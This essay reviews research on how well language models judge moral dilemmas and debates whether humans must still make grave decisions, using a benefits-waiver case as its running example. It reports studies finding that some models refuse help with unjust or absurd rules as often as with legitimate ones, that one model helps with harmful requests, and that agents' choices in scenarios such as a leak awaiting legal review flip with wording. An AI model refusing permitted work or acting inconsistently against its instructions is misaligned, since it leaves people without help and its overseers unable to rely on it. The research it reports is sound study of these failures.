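On the published dilemmas, models did better than the public in 13 of 30 comparisons and worse in none. On the new dilemmas, they did better in one comparison and worse in five. The gaps were modest. The estimates imply that judges would prefer GPT-4o's choice of relevant facts to the public's about 58% of the time on the published dilemmas, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time on the new ones.

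The reversal fits the imitation argument. But besides being unfamiliar, the new dilemmas used more neutral language and contained more distracting detail than the published ones, so the experiment cannot show which change hurt the models. The models were also at a disadvantage because each one's first answer was compared with the best of several human answers. On the other hand, their polished writing may have impressed the judges.

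The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. This may be because ordinary people reason about everyday dilemmas as well as philosophers do, or because the judges, who were also ordinary people, didn't value what the philosophers added. If the second explanation is right, the judges' preferences are also an imperfect measure of the models.

A team including several of the same researchers tested eight newer LLMs in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They used 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 had written. The cases covered concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in personal, professional and public life. Each model listed the morally relevant facts in a case, then did so again after the researchers had added noise in the form of irrelevant detail, an emotional story or an unrelated chat history.

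The researchers used software to compare the meaning of the two lists. Noise often changed how many facts a model listed, but the content stayed similar for all eight models. By the same standard, a competent caseworker who notices the son's illness in a one-paragraph summary should also notice it in the three-page letter.

This is the closest thing to a rerun on newer models, and it contradicts the earlier result. But it measures stability, so a model that overlooks the phone call in both versions would still pass. An overall similarity score could also hide the loss of one important fact. Kilov and colleagues assume, based on earlier comparisons with people, that models do well on clean cases, and they did not give people the new test.

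Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes that noticing relevant facts in written cases "basically seems solved". He adds that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones. But noise badly confused a very small model with half a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Lazar's research has had funding from OpenAI, among others. He has published results on both sides, which makes the change of view more credible, but a replication by another group would help.

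Written cases also leave out much of the work of moral judgement, because somebody has already turned a family's life into a few paragraphs. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a test that uses first-person video to examine whether models understand social norms in physical settings. The best models tested in 2025 scored far below people. Lazar objects that many of the test's multiple-choice questions are ambiguous, but he agrees that success with text does not guarantee success with images.

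### Reasons, weights and the philosophers' marking schemes

Listing the relevant facts is only the first step in a moral analysis. Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues (2025) created a test called MoReBench to examine the steps that follow. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, 500 of them public, and philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each. A model might earn points for considering the child's health or for explaining why the department's mistake matters. An LLM then checks the model's answer against each criterion.

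Zhu and Lazar scored answers from 13 models on the public dilemmas, and the models earned between 63.4% and 75.1% of the marks. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026.

A score of 70% is hard to interpret because no philosophers took the same test. A philosopher who wrote a page about the mother's debt might also miss several points on a colleague's list. Kierans and colleagues also object that a model can get credit for mentioning a consideration without using it in its reasoning. The test adjusts for length, which could favour a short answer that meets the criteria but explains little.

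Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to do what the philosophers had done and write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas. They then measured how much of the philosophers' schemes each model's versions captured. The three frontier models (the most capable available) captured between 83.6% and 89.0%. Their open answers to the same dilemmas had scored between 68.2% and 71.9%.

| Model | Philosophers' points captured in a marking scheme | Score for an open answer |
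|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The results suggest that a model can identify more considerations in a dilemma than it includes in one answer. Asking for a checklist may bring out some that an essay would omit. This is useful for decision support because a caseworker could ask for all the considerations that bear on the waiver and then weigh them herself.

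The small models' scores make the result harder to interpret. A model with 3 billion parameters came within 8 points of the best frontier model, and two other small models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in the open answers, all four small models were at least 9 points behind every frontier model. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task. Another possible explanation is that a long list of general points, such as "considers everyone affected" and "admits uncertainty", matches most marking schemes. A researcher could check this by scoring a list written without reading the dilemma.

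Across 100 dilemmas, 11 models also listed 5,748 points that the philosophers had not, and omitted 2,542 of theirs. The dilemmas were chosen because the philosophers' lists for them seemed to contain the most unique points. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration. On consequences, harm and benefit, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878.

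They also object that many of MoReBench's criteria are too specific. The philosophers were told that each criterion should cover one aspect of an answer and reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, since a model should not lose a point about the child's welfare for failing to use a particular phrase. But Zhu and Lazar report that some of the philosophers' criteria required an answer to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Dropping the explanation makes a criterion clearer, but a marker can then check only whether the model mentioned the consideration, not whether it weighed it.

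The rewritten test also separates models poorly. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 89.5%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro and just below GPT-5.4. LLMs rewrote the criteria and marked the answers, so a shared bias could have raised all the scores. Zhu and Lazar say their method cannot test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasons given for it. Their results are better evidence that models can list moral considerations than that models can weigh them.

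### Verdicts that change with the wording

A model can list the right considerations and still judge unreliably. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn, Rasgaitis and colleagues (2026) collected 60 emotional texts and images that had no bearing on the moral question. Adding them to a prompt could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, and negative material was especially likely to make the answers worse. A benefits caseworker might ask about the mother's debt in a chat that already contains a distressing story about another family, and that story could affect the model's answer.

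Kilov and colleagues tested newer models on a set of Shaw's texts and found that they still listed much the same relevant facts. The two findings may be compatible, because Shaw and colleagues measured judgements rather than lists of facts. An irrelevant story could change how much weight a model gives each fact without changing which facts it lists. Newer models may also be steadier, and repeating Shaw's original measurement on them would help to distinguish between these explanations.

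Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found amplified cognitive biases in the moral decisions of LLMs. Their study appeared in mid-2025, so it covers only models from before then. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, such as treating the same outcome differently when someone describes it as a loss rather than a missed gain. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several things that shift human moral judgements too, including the framing of an outcome, its emotional force and how close the people involved are to each other. A fair comparison would measure how much more a model is swayed than the caseworker it would advise.

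The most recent evidence comes from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026), which tested nine frontier models in the role of an AI agent that had to act or hold back. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of her budget.

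The researchers wrote each scenario in five ways without changing any relevant fact. They also created five levels of severity, with the leak ranging from a contained breach to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination 100 times. A coherent agent could choose either option, but its choices should not depend on the wording. If it switched from waiting to acting as the harm increased, it should not switch back at a higher severity.

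None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, rewording alone shifted the rate at which a model took the action by 99 percentage points. A model that did well in one scenario did not reliably do well in another.

The 99 points are a maximum. The researchers chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible, so inconsistency is less alarming than a clearly wrong choice would be. The models also had to choose between two actions under time pressure, whereas an adviser could explain its doubts. Libert and colleagues deliberately set no human baseline, so their results do not show that officials are more consistent than the models.

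The finding still matters for the waiver. Two mothers whose debts, children's illnesses and phone calls are the same should not get different advice because one writes more formally. An office could have software reword each request five times and alert the caseworker if the recommendation changes. A change would give her a reason to look harder at the case, though a recommendation that stays the same could still be wrong.

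Lazar also considers coherence the main unsolved problem. In one experiment, his team wrote sets of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason than the last. To take a simple example, the statements might describe saving one person, then ten, then a hundred. A model should prefer each statement to some unrelated alternative at least as often as it prefers the weaker ones. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained to be an assistant.

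Too little variation can also be a fault. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 LLMs to six well-known dilemmas, including one about Heinz, who considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others from 2025. The researchers used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment through following social rules to applying universal principles.

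The models reasoned at the two highest stages in 86% of answers, compared with about 20% for people. Each model also stayed at almost the same stage across all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism because they think training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally produces such thinking.

The sameness is weaker evidence than it appears, because two answers at the same stage can give entirely different reasons, and a thoughtful philosopher might appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. LLMs also assigned the stages, and may have been responding to the same high-minded vocabulary that the researchers distrust.

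A mismatch between reasons and choices is more worrying. The two broadly matched in most models, but some models argued from universal principles and then chose actions that better fitted a lower stage. For example, a model might write that life matters more than property and then advise Heinz to obey the law and not steal the drug. The gap was largest in medium-sized models and smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning.

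Models can also give too much weight to rules. Lazar describes a study he ran with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, in which users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed. Grok, from xAI, made the opposite mistake and helped with many harmful requests too. Claude and Gemini told the cases apart better, although they also refused some requests they should have helped with. Waivers exist because strict recovery is sometimes wrong, so a model that defers to every rule would be a poor adviser on when to grant one.

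Lazar distinguishes knowing which action the reasons support from being disposed to take it. When a model only advises a caseworker, the knowledge may be enough, because the caseworker takes the action. An agent that decides by itself needs both. There is better evidence that current models have the knowledge, at least for written cases, and Lazar thinks they probably reason about morality better than the median person. Tests of agents' choices give less reason for confidence that they have the disposition.

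### Finding a third option

Most of these tests offer fixed options, but a good caseworker may find a better one than waiving or recovering the debt. She could compromise by waiving half and postponing the rest until the son's treatment ends. She could also reframe the problem by treating the case as a fault in the department's procedures and asking whether its own budget should bear the loss.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models handle options beyond a dilemma's original two. They wrote 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations that an AI agent might face. Each had two original options, plus a compromise and a reframed alternative. Five people and 15 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each dilemma.

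People and most models chose the compromise more often than any other option, except in dilemmas about safety and security, where both tended to prefer one of the original options. A compromise can be a poor choice when somebody is in immediate danger.

Who wrote the alternatives affected the models' choices far more than people's. People chose one of the two alternatives 60.4% of the time when a person had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The models' average rose from 41.0% to 82.0%. The human and GPT-5 alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the models' increase. But people's choices hardly changed, which suggests that the models were responding to something about how GPT-5 writes.

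If models favour text written by other models, tests that use an LLM as the judge could overstate how well LLMs reason. Zhu and Lazar used LLM judges, as did Kasat and colleagues. The tasks were different, and a judge that checks an answer against a criterion has less freedom than one that chooses the best option. Comparing the judges' scores with a sample of human marks would show whether they are inflated.

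Choi and colleagues also compared alternatives written by people, most of them graduate students or graduates, with alternatives from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. Evaluators generally preferred the models' suggestions, which met more of the structural and ethical criteria. But better-structured suggestions tended to be less practical. For example, a model might propose postponing half the mother's debt and setting up an independent fund to cover the rest. This plan respects both the family and the public finances, but a caseworker has no such fund and no power to create one.

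## Why a person might have to decide even if the machine judges well

Suppose a retired caseworker lives next door to the mother and has better judgement than anyone at the department. If she writes the mother a note waiving the debt, the mother still owes the money. Good judgement doesn't give a person the authority to decide. Even if a machine judged waivers better than every official, someone would have to justify giving it that authority.

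For some decisions, only the quality of the result seems to matter. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine produces it. But Tasioulas thinks using a robot judge would sacrifice important values, even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's.

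Philosophers and lawyers have argued, on grounds of accountability, reciprocity and skill, that a person must decide even if the machine judges well. Better scores on moral tests would therefore not refute their arguments.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

The accountability argument has three premises:

1. Someone must answer for a grave decision.
2. Only a moral agent can answer for one.
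3. A machine is not a moral agent.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, defends a version of the argument that machines should not make grave decisions. She distinguishes original decisions, which require independent thinking, from derivative ones, which carry out what somebody else has already decided. In her example, an emergency nurse follows the hospital's guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, because the nurse applied them correctly. A machine could do the nurse's sorting, as long as a person was willing to take responsibility for it.

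Alrawashdeh argues that if a machine made an original decision, there would be nobody to hold responsible. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in treating blame as a matter of attitudes such as resentment. Resentment is appropriate only towards an agent that grasps moral reasons, so it can be appropriate towards a person who punches you but not towards a cat that bites you. She thinks a computer could not grasp moral reasons unless it was conscious and felt pleasure, pain and emotion.

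Her distinction may permit more automation than she intends. She counts judges' decisions as derivative because judges apply laws that others wrote, so a machine could apparently pass sentence if legislators agreed to answer for it. But she also accepts that many decisions are only partly derivative, and choosing a sentence from a wide legal range is surely one of them. The waiver is another, since the department wrote the guidance but the caseworker decides how much each factor counts.

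Machines that learn from data create a further problem, known as the responsibility gap. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine answers for what it does because they control it. But a machine that learns may act in ways that neither could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot take the blame itself. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, traces the term to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

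One objection is that the organisation using the machine can answer for it. Constantino argues in *Accountable AI* that accountability depends on the obligations of both the developers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. Suppose a department knows that its software sometimes overlooks a child's illness. It can't predict which family the software will fail, but it has chosen to expose all of them to that risk. It can apologise, pay compensation and fix the software. The gap in accountability is then much narrower than it looked, because the department accepted the risk even though nobody controlled the particular result.

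Compensation may not be enough, however, because taxpayers provide the money and no particular person has to face the mother. Alrawashdeh thinks being able to tell a wrongdoer "you have wronged me" helps victims come to terms with what happened. Susienka argues that even when an insurer is right to refuse to pay for a life-saving treatment, the patient still deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and thinks people such as doctors and judges owe it to those in their care or under their authority.

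Susienka's argument also counts against much human decision-making. A caseworker who spends three minutes on each of forty requests hardly bears the weight of any of them. If the mother is owed real attention, the department would have to give its staff the time to provide it.

A second objection is that making a person answer for the machine may create a scapegoat, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish termed a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the organisation and its technology. For example, a department might discipline a caseworker for approving a harsh recommendation even though it never gave her access to the mother's letter.

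Defenders of the accountability argument can reply that this caseworker never really made the decision. That seems right, but their conclusion then requires a person who has the information, time and power to decide differently. If the department doesn't provide these, the managers who designed her job should answer for the result.

### Those who judge should be open to judgement

The reciprocity argument is about the relationship between the person who judges and the person being judged:

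1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A machine is not open to it, since it cannot stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
3. So a machine should not judge people, even if it would do so more accurately.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) call judgement role-reversible when the person judging could also be judged. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be a defendant next year, which gives her reason to think "there but for the grace of God".

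Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. In the case of the waiver, they might mean that software cancelling debts under a fixed guideline would be applying a policy, whereas a merciful caseworker could insist on the money and chooses not to. The mother might not care about this difference as long as she can buy groceries. If the department caused the overpayment, she might also say that she is asking for fairness, not mercy.

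Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges may be able to achieve without it. For example, role-reversibility might discourage cruelty by reminding judges that they could be in the defendant's place, but this reminder may be unnecessary for a machine that has no grudges.

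Role reversal is also often unlikely in practice. A well-paid judge runs little risk of eviction, and a caseworker with a permanent job may never claim the benefit she administers. A defender could reply that the same law applies to her, and that this is enough even if she never needs it. Tasioulas considers reciprocity among fellow citizens central to the rule of law. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, he says that even if AI made better decisions, it would be doubtful whether it could answer for them or show the solidarity possible when one human judges another.

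Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see judgement as an exercise of self-rule, so on their view citizens have to do the judging. But citizens could also govern themselves by electing a parliament that votes to use machine judges and can vote to remove them. If that is enough for self-government, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection succeeds, but if self-government includes judging individual cases, no improvement in the machine would answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument.

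### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some writers conclude that people have a right to a human decision. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, describes this right as emerging. According to CCR Voices, he thinks it could fit among universal human rights because the reasons for it, such as due process, equality and dignity, resemble those for existing rights. Susienka defends the right only in some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which.

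Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that there is a general right to one. People choose a machine's design, select its training data and label the examples, so every machine decision already has a human element. Huq therefore concludes that the right makes sense only if it concerns timing, so that a person must exercise judgement after the machine has classified the individual. Its defenders then have to explain why judgement at that point matters so much.

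Huq considers four possible reasons for a right to a human decision. People might decide more accurately, give the individual a better chance to take part, provide more individual consideration and better reasons, or prevent wider harm to society. He finds that none of these justifies a general right. He also doubts that machines are less transparent than people, since nobody can inspect a judge's thoughts either.

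Huq thinks dignity could be a reason to prefer the machine to a human decision maker. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese quotes him on the indignity of having a powerful stranger air and assess your flaws, perhaps in a hurry or out of dislike. The mother might rather give her bank statements to software than explain to an official why she spent the money. Coglianese expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision.

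Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. In one of his cases, an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Better software would protect later applicants, but the right Huq proposes might leave out the human review that Taylor needed of her own file.

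The two sides are closer on the waiver than they seem. Susienka mistakenly cites Huq as an advocate of the right, but Huq also thinks that machines should not make morally charged decisions. Huq presents this as one of the technology's limits, so his reason for excluding machines would weaken if they overcame those limits, while Susienka's would remain.

### Losing the ability to decide

A person might also need to decide in order to stay good at it. Brian Patrick Green (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The argument runs roughly as follows:

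1. People stay good at hard moral decisions only by making them.
2. If machines make those decisions, people will get too little practice.
3. People need the skill to notice a machine's mistakes and to take over when it fails.
4. So people should keep making some hard moral decisions.

Green supports the first premise with an analogy. He writes that airlines use autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight, while pilots keep control of take-off and landing so they don't lose the skills needed for them. He gives no measurements of people's moral skill before and after they hand decisions to machines.

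Moral judgement may not fade without practice the way flying skills do. A caseworker who stops deciding waivers still has to settle quarrels between her children and decide whether to report a colleague. Practice may also teach her less than it teaches a pilot, who knows immediately when she has landed badly, because a caseworker may never hear what happened to the family she refused. Professional philosophers have plenty of practice at moral reasoning, yet the judges in the tests by Kilov and colleagues rated the philosophers' answers no higher than the public's.

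A direct test would be to randomly assign new caseworkers either to decide waivers alone or to approve a machine's decisions. After a year, both groups would decide the same new cases without help. They would also review some machine decisions containing serious mistakes. If the group that had approved the machine's decisions did worse, that would support the argument much better than an analogy with pilots does.

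A critic could accept that the skill fades and still object to using real families for practice. Caseworkers could train on old files instead, much as pilots train in simulators. Green himself says that losing a skill can be partly good. Few people in rich countries could run a subsistence farm, and this frees them for other work.

A shopper who has never grown wheat can still tell when bread is stale, but people who have lost their moral skill may be unable to tell when a decision is bad. Green fears that very few people would be able to recognize an AI's mistakes. This is a good reason to keep some people in practice, but it doesn't show that they must make every moral decision. If a caseworker could maintain the skill by deciding fifty waivers a year, the machine could decide the rest.

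### The case against relying on people

The argument against leaving decisions to people is that they are inconsistent and biased. Two caseworkers might treat mothers in identical circumstances differently because one caseworker is more generous, and a single caseworker might treat them differently because she dislikes one mother's accent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls unwanted variation in judgement "noise", and some people hope that algorithms will reduce it.

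Tasioulas replies that some of this variation may be acceptable, because when values conflict there may be several reasonable answers and no single best one. He criticises Kahneman and colleagues for treating bail as essentially a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, which leaves out the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. But a range of reasonable answers doesn't excuse prejudice, and it wouldn't comfort a mother who had to repay everything when her neighbour, with the same facts, repaid nothing. Tasioulas accepts that balancing judges' freedom against equal treatment is difficult.

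In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2023) gives seven reasons people might automate some decisions with a moral component. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the harms in any of his examples. Human review is much more feasible in some of the examples than in others.

| Reason | Example | Possibility of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A driverless car must brake or swerve | None before the car acts |
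| Scale | Whether to show each of millions of users a sensitive advert | People can check a sample |
| Complex optimisation | Matching kidney donors with patients | People can compare the result with their own |
| Better knowledge of consequences | Proposing a drug or treatment | Poor if nobody understands the machine's reasons |
| A transparent process | Allocating scarce medical resources or housing | Overruling the machine can undo the benefit |
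| Poor human judgement | Holding back an email that someone writes while drunk | Another person can sometimes check it |
| Lower cost | Choosing which callers to a health hotline speak to a person | People can check a sample |

Kidney exchange is the hardest example for anyone who wants machines only to advise. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a match. An exchange arranges swaps between such pairs, and AI already helps choose the swaps. Even finding the swaps that allow the most transplants is computationally hard, and a fair choice might also consider the patients' ages, health and dependants.

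A committee could ask the program for ten good plans and choose one, but the program would first have to discard almost all the possible plans, because even thirty yes-or-no choices allow more than a billion combinations. If it ignores that a patient has young children, it may leave the best plan off the shortlist. Conitzer argues that the program has to do some moral reasoning to produce a good shortlist. People can't do all the weighing when they choose from the list, though they can decide in advance what the program should value.

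Conitzer's argument from transparency also raises a problem for human oversight. A hospital can test a program on many invented patients before using it, and nobody can bribe the program. If doctors can overrule it whenever they like, favouritism may return. Conitzer suggests that a hospital might let human judges overrule the program only by a supermajority.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue against automating decisions just because humans make them badly. They say that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also warn that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the decision itself. A waiver decision might become a calculation based on income and arrears that leaves out the mother's phone call. This objection is stronger against scoring software than against LLMs,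 which can read her letter. Solove and Matsumi also say that people are often bad at reviewing an algorithm's output, so adding a reviewer is not an easy solution.

Only some of Conitzer's reasons apply to waivers. Speed and scale matter little, because a decision about a debt can wait a week and very few people ask for a waiver. Bias and inconsistency matter more. If a machine really did better on these, that would be a strong argument against leaving the decision to human caseworkers.

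### Forty more patients

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to continue life support for 1,000 patients who can't speak for themselves. Its ethics committee would wrong 80 of them, either by ending care they would have wanted or by prolonging treatment they would have refused. A machine would wrong 40. Suppose everyone accepts these figures, though they would be very hard to establish in reality. If the hospital keeps the committee, what does it owe the 40 additional patients who are wronged as a result?

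The hospital may not be able to identify 40 particular people who account for the difference. If all 40 patients the machine would wrong are also among the committee's 80, switching to the machine would spare exactly 40 people. But if the two groups have only 10 patients in common, switching would spare 70 and wrong 30 whom the committee would have treated correctly.

Before anyone falls ill, nobody knows who will be in which group. If the errors are spread evenly, each patient has an 8% chance of being wronged by the committee and a 4% chance of being wronged by the machine. Someone might reasonably accept the higher risk because she wants a person to be accountable for the decision. That is a good reason to let her choose the committee in advance, but a weaker reason to impose it on everyone else. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, quoted in The Regulatory Review,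 similarly says that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate".

If the hospital keeps the committee for everyone, it owes the patients a justification for the extra wrongs. Under the accountability argument, their families have someone to confront, but most of them would presumably prefer that the hospital had not wronged the patient. Under the reciprocity argument, fellow citizens made the decision, but a family could answer that fellow citizens should also want the safer procedure. Neither reply refutes the argument it addresses, but defenders of either argument must believe human judgement is worth a substantial number of serious wrongs.

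Having the committee keep deciding, so that it stays skilled, might save more patients than it harms. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 such patients every year and the machine breaks down for one year in ten. In that year, a committee in regular practice would wrong 80 patients, while one out of practice would wrong 300.

| Arrangement | Wronged in nine normal years | Wronged in the breakdown year | Total |
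|---|---|---|---|
| Committee decides every case | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Machine decides every case while it works | 360 | 300 | 660 |
| Committee decides 100 cases a year, machine 900 | 396 | 80 | 476 |

Giving the committee 100 cases a year wrongs 4 more patients in each normal year but saves 220 in the breakdown year. The result depends on the invented figure of 300 and on 100 cases being enough practice. Even so, it suggests that the skill argument is a stronger reason to divide the cases than to give them all to people.

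The hospital could also have the committee and the machine decide every case separately, then send their disagreements to a second panel. If they share only 10 errors, they disagree about 100 patients, and the machine is right about 70 of those. A panel that got 80 right would reduce the total errors to 30, its own 20 plus the 10 shared ones. But if it got fewer than 70 right, the hospital would do better to follow the machine.

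Appeals are another option, but they can add errors. In the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's low grades and persuade officials to raise marks that were correct. In the hospital, families with lawyers might win 10 appeals that correct an error and 15 that create one, which would raise the total number of errors from 40 to 45. Huq therefore wants reviewers to examine the whole system's performance as well as individual complaints.

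As in the benefits office, it also matters who the errors affect. If most of the machine's 40 errors affected one minority, the hospital might have reason to prefer 80 scattered ones. Susienka describes how COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, more often wrongly rated Black people as high risk, although its owner rejects many of the criticisms.

### What people find acceptable

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people in the United States about 100 ways of using or treating AI for *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) and ticked any of five qualities that applied, including "risky" and "reduces accountability".

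| Use of AI | Average acceptability | Called it risky | Said it reduced accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Deciding eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | 3.75 | 68% | 46% |
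| Managing salary payments | 4.22 | 50% | 60% |

The order broadly fits the proposed division of labour, with payroll at the top and sentencing at the bottom. But even payroll scores barely above the neutral 4, and deciding who can get benefits scores below it. Concern about accountability can't explain the large gap between payroll and sentencing, because participants were about as likely to say that AI reduced accountability in one as in the other. They were much more likely to call sentencing risky.

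The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses. Some participants may have ticked "risky" because they already disliked a use. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the views of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the figure fell to 46.6%.

The wording of the questions may also have affected the ratings. The question about sentencing ruled out human review, while the one about benefits did not mention it. Neither included information about the AI's accuracy, so participants who objected may have been imagining one that judges badly. Only about 70 people rated each use, so small differences between averages are unreliable.

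Other questions can give a very different impression. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI, whereas letting AI draft new policies scored only 2.62 in the American survey. The countries and questions differed, and some Europeans may have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

Acceptance may also change as people get used to the technology. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it, with a correlation of 0.22. Experience may have reassured them, or people who already liked AI may have used it more. Huq suspects that what people find dehumanising today may seem ordinary to their children.

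Even a stable majority would not settle who should decide. Most people will never ask for a waiver or seek asylum, so a survey mainly records what they would accept for somebody else. If the mother has a right to a human decision, she has it even if 90% of the public would let a machine decide. If she has no such right, she might still be denied a better decision because the public is uneasy about machines. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the people who then chose where to look found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

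## When a suggestion is in effect the decision

Suppose a caseworker opens the mother's request for a waiver and the screen already shows "refuse". The law gives the decision to the caseworker, but whether she makes it depends on what she can still do after seeing that word. A machine's output is advice if the person who receives it can:

1. know the reasons for it
2. get other information
3. disagree without a penalty
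4. change the result

These conditions can fail separately. The software might show a score without reasons. It might show the reasons but not the mother's letter, so that the caseworker can check the logic but not the facts. The caseworker might have the whole file but also a manager who counts how often she departs from the recommendation. Or she might be able to record her disagreement in a comment box, but the payment system recovers the debt anyway.

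A caseworker who grants a waiver against all the evidence should have to explain why. But if she must write two pages to reject the software's recommendation and nothing to accept it, she is being penalized for disagreeing. The office could remove the difference by asking for the same short explanation either way.

The conditions are also matters of degree. An experienced caseworker may know how to get the recording of the mother's phone call, while a trainee may not know that recordings exist. The same suggestion to refuse could then be advice to the experienced caseworker and practically an instruction to the trainee.

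### How much the machine leaves open

Machines can contribute to a decision in several forms, which usually leave the person less to do as one moves down this table.

| Form | What the caseworker sees | What is left for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Income, payments and dates of phone calls | Decide what matters, weigh it and choose |
| Prediction | "72% likely to repay within two years" | Decide how much that likelihood should count |
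| Ranked options | Recover everything; waive half; waive everything | Check the order and look for missing options |
| Single recommendation | "Refuse" | Look for reasons to disagree |
| Default | "Recovery starts on Friday" | Notice the case and stop it in time |

Engineers have long used a similar scale. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, and by level 4 it suggests one, which the person may ignore. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person stops it in time. Moving from level 5 to level 6 therefore changes a human in the loop to a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person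 afterwards.

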